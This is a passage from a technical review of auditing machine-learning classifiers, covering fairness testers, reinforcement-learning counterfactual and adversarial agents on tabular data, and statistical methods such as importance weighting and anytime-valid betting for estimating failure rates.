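Aequitas had a success rate 4 to 20 times that of random testing. It took 208 seconds to find 10,000 discriminatory inputs for the neural network, while random testing took 6,157 seconds. It still used many queries. The search on the fair SVM generated 357,375 inputs, and testing each with both genders takes about 715,000 queries.

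The 70% figure probably includes many repeats. Udeshi and colleagues put the number of possible inputs at about a million and estimate that 3.86% of them, or about 38,600, are discriminatory for the fair SVM. But the 70.32% of generated inputs counted as discriminatory come to about 251,000, so most of them must be duplicates unless the number of possible inputs is much larger than stated.

Some of the inputs may also describe impossible people, because Aequitas draws values without checking that they fit together. Even changing the protected attribute can create a contradiction. The version of the census data used by Samoilescu and colleagues has a relationship column with values such as "Husband". If a tester changes only the sex in a husband's record, the new record describes a female husband, so a different prediction would be weak evidence of discrimination.

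The fair SVM had a higher rate of discriminatory inputs than the ordinary one, even under random testing. It may still have met its designers' goal, because a model can approve men and women at the same overall rate while treating otherwise identical individuals differently. A lender therefore has to say which kind of fairness it requires.

Later fairness testers search more effectively, but they don't use reinforcement learning either. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes ADF, a tool from 2020 that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as earlier methods on tabular data, but computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) criticises Aequitas for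 a low success rate and uses a genetic search that needs only the model's outputs. *MAFT* (2024) also needs only the outputs, which it uses to estimate the gradient.

No known reinforcement-learning tool tests tabular classifiers for individual discrimination. Such a tool would be worth training only if it beat the genetic search and MAFT, since beating random testing is no longer much of an achievement.

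### Agents that look for counterfactuals

Most reinforcement-learning work on tabular data concerns explanation or advice. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025), for example, trains a policy to recommend changes that will still help a refused applicant later. These agents are useful evidence for auditors because they edit records until a decision flips, as an audit agent would have to.

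*ReLAX* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first such methods, originally called ReLACE. At each step, the agent picks a column it hasn't yet changed and decides how far to move its value. The designer can exclude columns and restrict the direction or size of a change. The edits may still break causal links between columns, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

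The agent loses reward as the record moves away from the original and gains 1 when the decision flips. Ignoring discounting, a successful episode earns:

R = 1 − λ × d

Here d is the final distance from the original record and λ sets how heavily distance is penalized. If d is 2, the agent receives a reward of 0.8 with λ = 0.1, but −1 with λ = 1, where it would do better to leave the record almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that larger values of λ produced fewer flips.

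The agent was tested on four small classification datasets, with 208 to 5,000 records and 8 to 60 numerical columns, and on one dataset of house prices. None of the datasets concerned credit or income. When only a few columns could change, the agent flipped more decisions than the alternatives, including LORE, which learns simple rules from artificial records near the original. With looser limits, LORE sometimes matched or beat the agent. The general version of the agent took 1,500 seconds, including training, compared with 2,100 for LORE.

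Time isn't a good substitute for query counts, though. Chen and colleagues allow up to 50,000 steps per record. The agent can change each column only once, so an attempt lasts at most 60 steps even on the widest dataset, and the 50,000-step limit presumably covers many attempts. If the agent used every step allowed, training on 500 records would take 25 million queries.

Samoilescu and colleagues' agent produces the whole edited record in one step, so its task is a contextual bandit problem. They tested it on census income records and four other datasets, with five kinds of classifier. Saleem and colleagues later tested their step-by-step agent on seven datasets, including three on credit or income. The table compares the share of decisions each agent flipped with the share flipped by the random version of DiCE, which tries random changes to a growing number of columns.

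| Dataset | Agent | Flipped by the agent | Flipped by DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Samoilescu and colleagues | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Census income | Saleem and colleagues | 95% | 100% |
| German credit | Saleem and colleagues | 97% | 100% |
| Credit-card default | Saleem and colleagues | 99% | 100% |

Random search flipped slightly more decisions in every case. Learning helped more with keeping the edits small. On the census records, DiCE's changes to numerical columns were about nine times as large as those made by Samoilescu and colleagues' agent, although DiCE changed fewer categories. Smaller edits would help an auditor see which change caused a failure. Once trained, the agent produced all its records within seconds, while the other methods were allowed up to ten seconds per record.

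Saleem and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the agent should see the model's current decision. Adding the decision to the state raised the flip rate from 88% to 95% on census income and from 91% to 97% on German credit. Each episode ends when the decision flips, so it stays the same until then. The agent presumably uses it to determine whether to push the applicant towards approval or refusal. An audit agent that starts only from approved applicants wouldn't need it.

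These papers call a counterfactual "valid" if it flips the decision as intended, so a 99% validity rate doesn't mean that 99% of the records are valid test cases. Samoilescu and colleagues also measure realism, but they compare the whole set of edited records with real ones, which could hide individual records that make no sense. A flip can also correct a mistake. The census-income classifier that Saleem and colleagues used was 72.9% accurate, so more than a quarter of its decisions were wrong before the agent changed anything.

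One simple baseline avoids impossible people by returning the most similar real person in the training data who received the other decision. On the census records, it found a suitable person 91% of the time. An auditor who has the training data could try this baseline first, though it can only return people already in that data.

### An agent tested on fraud detectors

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of using reinforcement learning to find outright errors in tabular models. It trains an agent to get fraudulent card payments past a classifier. Every payment is fraudulent by design, so each one the classifier accepts is an error, and nobody has to label it.

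The researchers compared the agent with a simple method that imitates genuine payments. The agent usually did better against neural networks, especially when it controlled only some of the columns. Random forests were harder to fool. In one test where the agent controlled every column, it averaged 75% success over 4,000 attempts, while the imitation method reached 86%. The imitation method had sample data that the agent lacked, which makes the agent's results more impressive. The researchers suggest that learning may be most useful when an audit can change only a few columns.

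### How many failures survive realistic constraints

Simonetto and colleagues show how much constraints can change the results. They count an altered record as a failure only if it fools the model and satisfies every rule. For one dataset, on credit scoring, they altered only records of refused loans. The table gives each model's accuracy on these records before and after a search with CAPGD, their method that includes the repair step. A larger drop in accuracy means the search found more failures.

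| Target model | Before edits | After CAPGD | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 42.4 |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 68.1 |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 64.4 |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 10.9 |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 61.1 |

Two older search methods, LowProFool and CPGD, found almost no valid failures on the same records. CPGD left the accuracy of all five models unchanged, and LowProFool lowered only TabTransformer's, by 0.3 percentage points. This scoring treats edits that fooled the model but broke a rule the same as edits that didn't fool it, so it can't show what share of apparent failures were valid. But the CAPGD results show that the older methods missed many valid failures. An auditor using only those methods might have wrongly concluded that the models were robust.

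CAPGD has the same weakness on harder data. On network-traffic records with 360 constraints, it left the accuracy of all five models unchanged, at 95% or more. Simonetto and colleagues then combined it with a genetic search, MOEVA, to make CAA. CAA lowered accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points more than CAPGD alone, presumably on this dataset, and it was the most effective method in 17 of 20 settings. CAPGD needs the model's gradients, so an outside auditor would have to rely on MOEVA.

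An altered input can satisfy the constraints and still have a different correct answer. Simonetto and colleagues allow a total change of 0.5. If each column runs from 0 to 1, an applicant's income could rise by half its full range, and the model might then be right to approve the loan. Some of the "failures" on refused loans may therefore be ordinary counterfactuals.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes another search method, which needs only the model's final decision. It ranks the columns by their influence on the output, changes the most influential ones until the decision flips, then undoes as much of the change as possible. The paper reports success rates above 90% with few queries per record. The method checks ranges, whole numbers, categories and business rules, but the paper doesn't specify those rules, so it isn't clear whether linked columns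 stay consistent. Ranking the columns can also require queries.

### Turning a counterfactual agent into an audit agent

An auditor could adapt a counterfactual agent by starting with approved applicants and allowing only edits that shouldn't hurt them, such as higher income or lower debt. Any refusal would then be a failure that nobody has to label. Condor and Pardos did something similar when they let their agent add only phrases that shouldn't raise a grade.

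Suppose the model approves any applicant whose estimated chance of approval is above 50%, and it estimates 61% for an applicant who earns 42,000 and owes 10,500. The agent raises the income to 48,000, and the estimate falls to 57%. The agent then lowers the debt to 6,000, and the software recalculates the debt-to-income ratio as 0.125. The estimate falls to 48%, so the model now refuses the applicant despite the higher income and lower debt.

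To look for unequal treatment, the agent would edit columns other than sex. At each step, the software would query the model twice, once with the record as a man and once as a woman, changing linked columns such as "Husband" to match. The agent would receive a reward when the two decisions differed.

No known study has tried either design on a credit or income model. A fair trial would compare the agent with both DiCE's random search and a genetic search.

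## What the failures found say about the model as a whole

Once an agent has found failures, the target model's owner will want to know how much they matter. The owner can't judge this from the agent's success rate, because the agent chose its tests to make the model fail.

### What 80 failures in 100 tests add up to

Suppose an agent tilts and darkens chest X-rays, and a classifier gets 80 of its 100 valid tests wrong. All 100 are strongly tilted, underexposed scans, a kind that makes up 0.1% of the scans the hospital really takes. If the tests represent those scans fairly, the region adds this much to the overall error rate:

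0.80 × 0.001 = 0.0008

That is 0.08 percentage points, or about 800 errors in a million scans. Those errors may well be worth fixing even though the average hardly changes.

The 80% failure rate is doubtful, because an agent also looks for the worst scans within a region. If the model fails on only 20% of the real scans there, the region adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate. If it fails on all of them, the region adds 0.1 points. The 100 tests don't measure the error rate on the other 99.9% of scans, which could be 1% or 15%.

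Fairness scores can also hide rare failures. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) measure unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups' average outputs. They point out that disparities in very rare regions contribute little to this measure, so a model could treat a few hundred people badly and still score well.

An agent that finds no failures hasn't shown that the model is safe. The model may have no serious failures, or the agent may have had a poor reward, too few queries or the wrong edits.

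Corso and colleagues place finding the most likely failure between two other tasks, finding any failure and estimating how often failures happen. An agent that looks for the most likely failure will report more realistic cases, but it still won't give a failure rate. Corso and colleagues describe estimating the probability of failure as the task that matters for acceptance and certification.

### Whether certification needs random samples

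Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, take the strict view. The three work at a software research centre, the University of Linz and the certification company TÜV Austria, and they wrote in response to a draft of the EU's AI Act. They want any certificate to rest on three things:

- a definition of the domain of use precise enough that someone could draw random samples from it
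- minimum performance requirements based on the risks
- a test on independent random samples from that domain

Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification. They require that no information about the test samples reach the developers before or during training, even through an engineer's memory, and details of a commercially important test set would sooner or later leak into training. The failures an agent finds would not qualify as a test set for certification, because they are not a random sample.

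Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that many testers judge 10 to 50 chosen cases and decide as they go what to try next and when to stop. They show that such a test can support valid conclusions, but agree that arbitrary sampling can't measure average performance.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more samples from critical regions if they justify the correction with precise mathematics. They also accept that random tests can't measure the risk from deliberate attacks. Much of the disagreement disappears once the auditor states exactly what is being certified. To certify that a model is wrong on at most 2% of scans, the auditor needs random samples or a correction for how the samples were chosen. Neither is needed to show that the model is weak on at least one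 sizeable group of patients, and an adaptive search will usually show this sooner.

### Weighting the tests

Importance weighting is the standard correction. It counts each failure according to how common its input is in use, compared with how often the search picks it. Uesato and colleagues estimate the failure rate as:

P̂ = (1/n) × Σ [p(xₜ) / q(xₜ)] × cₜ

Here n is the number of tests, p(x) is how often input x occurs in use, and q(x) is how often the search picks it. The outcome cₜ is 1 if test t fails and 0 if it passes.

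Suppose an auditor draws 200 tests, half at random from the tilted, dark region and half at random from all other scans. Each test has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 inside the region and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 outside it.

| Source of the tests | Tests | Failures | Weight | Added to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, dark scans | 100 | 80 | 0.002 | 0.08 points |
| All other scans | 100 | 1 | 1.998 | 1.00 points |

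The raw failure rate is 40.5%, but the weighted estimate is 1.08%. Nearly all of it comes from the single failure outside the region, so the estimate is fragile. One more failure there would have raised it to about 2.08%.

The formula is right on average only if the search has some chance of picking every input that can occur in use and make the model fail. An agent that has settled on one region breaks this condition, and weighting cannot correct for inputs the agent never tries. The auditor must also know p and q. A policy may give the probability of each edit, but nobody knows how often a particular generated photograph would turn up in use.

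Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing real starting conditions at random and keeping each with a probability that rises with its predicted chance of failure. The correction for this uneven sampling depends only on the known probability of keeping each condition. In their setting, the most precise scheme tests a condition twice as often if it is four times as likely to fail. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as every condition has some chance of being kept. An auditor could apply this to a pool of unlabelled scans, using a trained agent's predictions to set the probability that a radiologist reads each scan.

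Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tried a similar idea on existing data for neural-network classifiers. Their method, DeepEST, uses signs of likely error, such as low confidence, to make 80% of its draws and makes the other 20% at random. It then corrects the accuracy estimate for the uneven sampling. With the same number of labels, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as earlier sampling methods, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. An auditor can therefore use one set of labels both to find errors and to estimate accuracy, at least when selecting real inputs instead of generating them.

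In *Active Testing* (2021), estimates from deliberately chosen tests clearly overstated the model's error until the researchers corrected them. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a correction for tests picked one at a time from a fixed pool, where each pick changes the other tests' chances of being picked.

An automatic judge can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge marks 3% of 100,000 outputs as wrong. People check a random 500 of the 100,000 outputs and find an error rate one percentage point higher than the judge's rate on the same 500. Adding that point to the judge's 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, although a poor judge saves few human labels. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines this correction with weighted sampling.

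### Betting that the model has a weak group

Zhou and colleagues treat an audit as a series of bets. Their starting hypothesis is that the model has no weak group, meaning no group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use and on which accuracy falls below a set threshold. With a minimum share of 5% and a threshold of 85%, the simplest version works like this:

1. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and names a group that might be weak.
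2. The auditor draws one input at random from that group, and someone judges the model's output.
3. The money grows if the output is wrong and shrinks if it is right.
4. The auditor stays with the group or names another, then bets again. If the money reaches 20, the auditor rejects the hypothesis.

The size of each change depends on how accurate the auditor expects the model to be on the group. If the auditor expects 65% accuracy, a wrong output multiplies the money by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and a right one multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76.

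| Test | Output | Money after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 2.33 |
| 2 | Right | 1.78 |
| 3 | Wrong | 4.16 |
| 4 | Wrong | 9.71 |
| 5 | Right | 7.43 |
| 6 | Wrong | 17.33 |
| 7 | Wrong | 40.45 |

If the group's true accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 0.76 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 1, so the bet is fair. At higher accuracy, the auditor loses money on average. If the model has no weak group, then no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the auditor looks at every result, changes groups and stops at will, which is why statisticians call the method "anytime-valid". With an ordinary significance test, an auditor who checks after every result will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

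This simple version uses a fixed guess of 65%, which suits some groups badly, so a better version updates the guess as results arrive. The simple version also recovers slowly from early losses. Twenty right outputs in a row would shrink the money to less than 0.005, and an auditor who then found a weak group would take a long time to win it back. The most advanced version holds some money back for bets that start later.

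To pass the audit, a model must go through a second series of bets, against the claim that the auditor's strategy will settle on a weak group within a set budget, such as 40 tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully test this claim before the budget runs out. If the bettor guesses 95% accuracy, a pass takes at least 27 correct outputs in a row, so the earliest possible pass comes at test 66. A pass means only that this strategy failed to settle on a weak group. It would certify the model as a whole only if the strategy were sure to find a weak group eventually, if one exists, and the budget were large enough.

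### What the betting experiments found

Zhou and colleagues first simulated a model that was weak at chemistry, using 448 graduate-level science questions. The auditor's software retrained a predictor after each answer and sampled questions where predicted accuracy was lowest. With the most advanced bets, this method found the weakness more often than the other adaptive versions did. An auditor who knew the weak spot from the start needed only 15 to 25 answers. The model often passed when the auditor followed a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly across subjects, which is direct evidence that a clean result can come from a poor search.

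The second experiment tested a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst of 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The version using the most advanced bets again needed fewer labels than every other auditor except one that was told in advance where to look.

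A third experiment, on photographs of 200 bird species, gave similar results. The researchers assigned an accuracy to each species instead of using the classifier's real errors, so the experiment tests the statistics, not the classifier. None of the three experiments used a reinforcement-learning agent.

To use these bets, such an agent would have to name a group before seeing the result and then draw the input at random, whereas an ordinary audit agent chooses the input itself. Zhou and colleagues add that if the auditor generates the inputs, the conclusion applies only to the generator's mix of inputs, not to real use. A group found this way may be rarer in real use than the minimum share.

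In the X-ray example, a group that makes up 0.1% of scans is too small to count when the minimum share is 5%. An auditor could lower the minimum to 0.1%, but would then have to sift through about 1,000 real scans for each test.

### How many queries an estimate needs

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask how many queries an auditor needs to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates to within an error ε. Random sampling needs a number proportional to 1/ε², so an error of one percentage point requires on the order of 10,000 queries, and halving the error requires four times as many.

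Choosing queries carefully reduces the number needed if the model is simple. For a linear classifier with d features, and groups whose features follow a normal distribution, Yan and Zhang's method needs on the order of d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 features and an error ε of one percentage point, it uses a few dozen queries per feature for each group, far fewer than the 10,000 given by 1/ε². For very flexible types of model, however, they prove that any method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² queries in the worst case. Random sampling is then close to the best possible, although a particular model may be easier to audit.

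The number of queries an audit needs also depends on the property being audited. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) estimates how often a random small change to an input flips the output. Its method needs on the order of 1/ε queries for this, but 1/ε² for the gap between groups. The first result is encouraging for metamorphic relations, since the rate at which a model breaks such a relation is a similar quantity.

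Ajarra and Basu's bias-probe method compares people from different groups instead of reconstructing the model. They prove upper and lower limits on the number of comparisons, answering a question Yan and Zhang left open. For comparisons of a given complexity, the upper limit grows no faster than 1/ε.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured the reduction in queries rather than proving it. They estimated how much better a language model ranks texts about one group than texts about another. Their method uses two stand-in models that both fit the answers so far, one implying the largest possible gap between the groups and the other the smallest. It then queries the language model on the texts where the two disagree most.

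| Texts | Allowed error | Active method | Stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Online comments | 0.05 | 80 queries | 452 queries |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 queries | 1,748 queries |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 queries | 212 queries |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a model the researchers had deliberately made very biased. The saving in the last row, with a commercial model and a looser target, was only about 30%. The method also assumes the texts already have correct labels, so it reduces the number of queries but not the human judgement needed.

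In lending, labels can cost more than queries, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) let the auditor override some refusals and count each default as a cost. On two real datasets, their audits cost about half as much as audits using simpler methods. Without assumptions about the applicants, the cost still grows with 1/ε², and they prove that no method can do much better.

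### An audit in two parts

An auditor can use an agent to find failure regions and random sampling to measure them. No known study has run this whole procedure with a reinforcement-learning agent, but each step uses standard methods:

1. The agent searches, and people confirm that its failures are valid.
2. The auditor turns each cluster of failures into a written rule, such as "tilted by more than 10 degrees and darker than a set level", and then leaves the rule alone.
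3. The auditor draws a large random sample of new inputs from real use and counts how many fit the rule. This needs no labels.
4. People label a random sample of the inputs that fit the rule and another of those that don't.
5. The auditor combines the two error rates according to the region's share of inputs.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 new scans fit the rule, and radiologists label all 100. The model is wrong on 60, compared with 80 of the agent's 100 tests, because the agent favoured the worst cases. Of 1,000 scans from outside the region, the model gets 20 wrong. The overall error rate is:

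0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.0206

That is about 2.1%, with a 95% margin of roughly plus or minus 0.9 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the scans outside the region, so labeling more of them would make the overall estimate more precise. The labels inside the region show how often the model fails there. A plain random sample of 1,100 scans would have included only about one scan from the region.

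If all 1,000 scans from outside the region had passed, the error rate there could still be as high as 0.3%. Sampling there is also the only way to catch common failures that the agent missed.

The procedure works only if the new inputs come from the real domain of use, their labels are right, and some of them fit the rule. If none of the 100,000 scans fits it, the region's share is probably below 0.003%, and the auditor can't measure how often the model fails there. The failure might still matter to an attacker, or after the hospital buys a new scanner.

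The model must also stay the same. Yan and Zhang show that a company could pass an accurate audit and then switch to a model that gives the same answers to the audit's queries but treats other people differently. In their example, a few random queries are enough for a rough estimate, but ruling out such a switch requires querying a large share of one group. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) object that a guarantee against such switches leaves the company almost no room to update its model. They propose identifying which updates would preserve the audited property. A simpler option is to certify one version and measure again after each change.

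### Keeping the search out of the measurement

A region's high error rate during the search may be partly due to luck. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of inputs everywhere, and an agent runs 20 random tests in each of 100 regions. The chance that at least one region shows six or more failures, an apparent error rate of at least 30%, is about two in three. If the auditor reports that rate from the same tests, the report will describe a weakness that doesn't exist, since 20 new tests in that region would show about two failures on average.

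The auditor should therefore set the measurement sample aside before the search starts. For X-rays, it's safer to divide the data by patient than by scan, because two scans of the same chest are nearly identical. The agent must not train on the reserved scans or receive reward from them, and an auditor who redraws a region after seeing its results on those scans needs a new sample. Betting lets the auditor change groups after every result, but it shows only whether a weak group exists, not how often the model fails there.

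If developers retrain the model on the failures the agent found, those inputs can no longer show whether the repair worked, because the model may have learned those particular inputs. The written rule can still pick out new scans of the same kind for testing the repair. The auditor should also label a new sample from outside the region, in case the repair has caused errors elsewhere.
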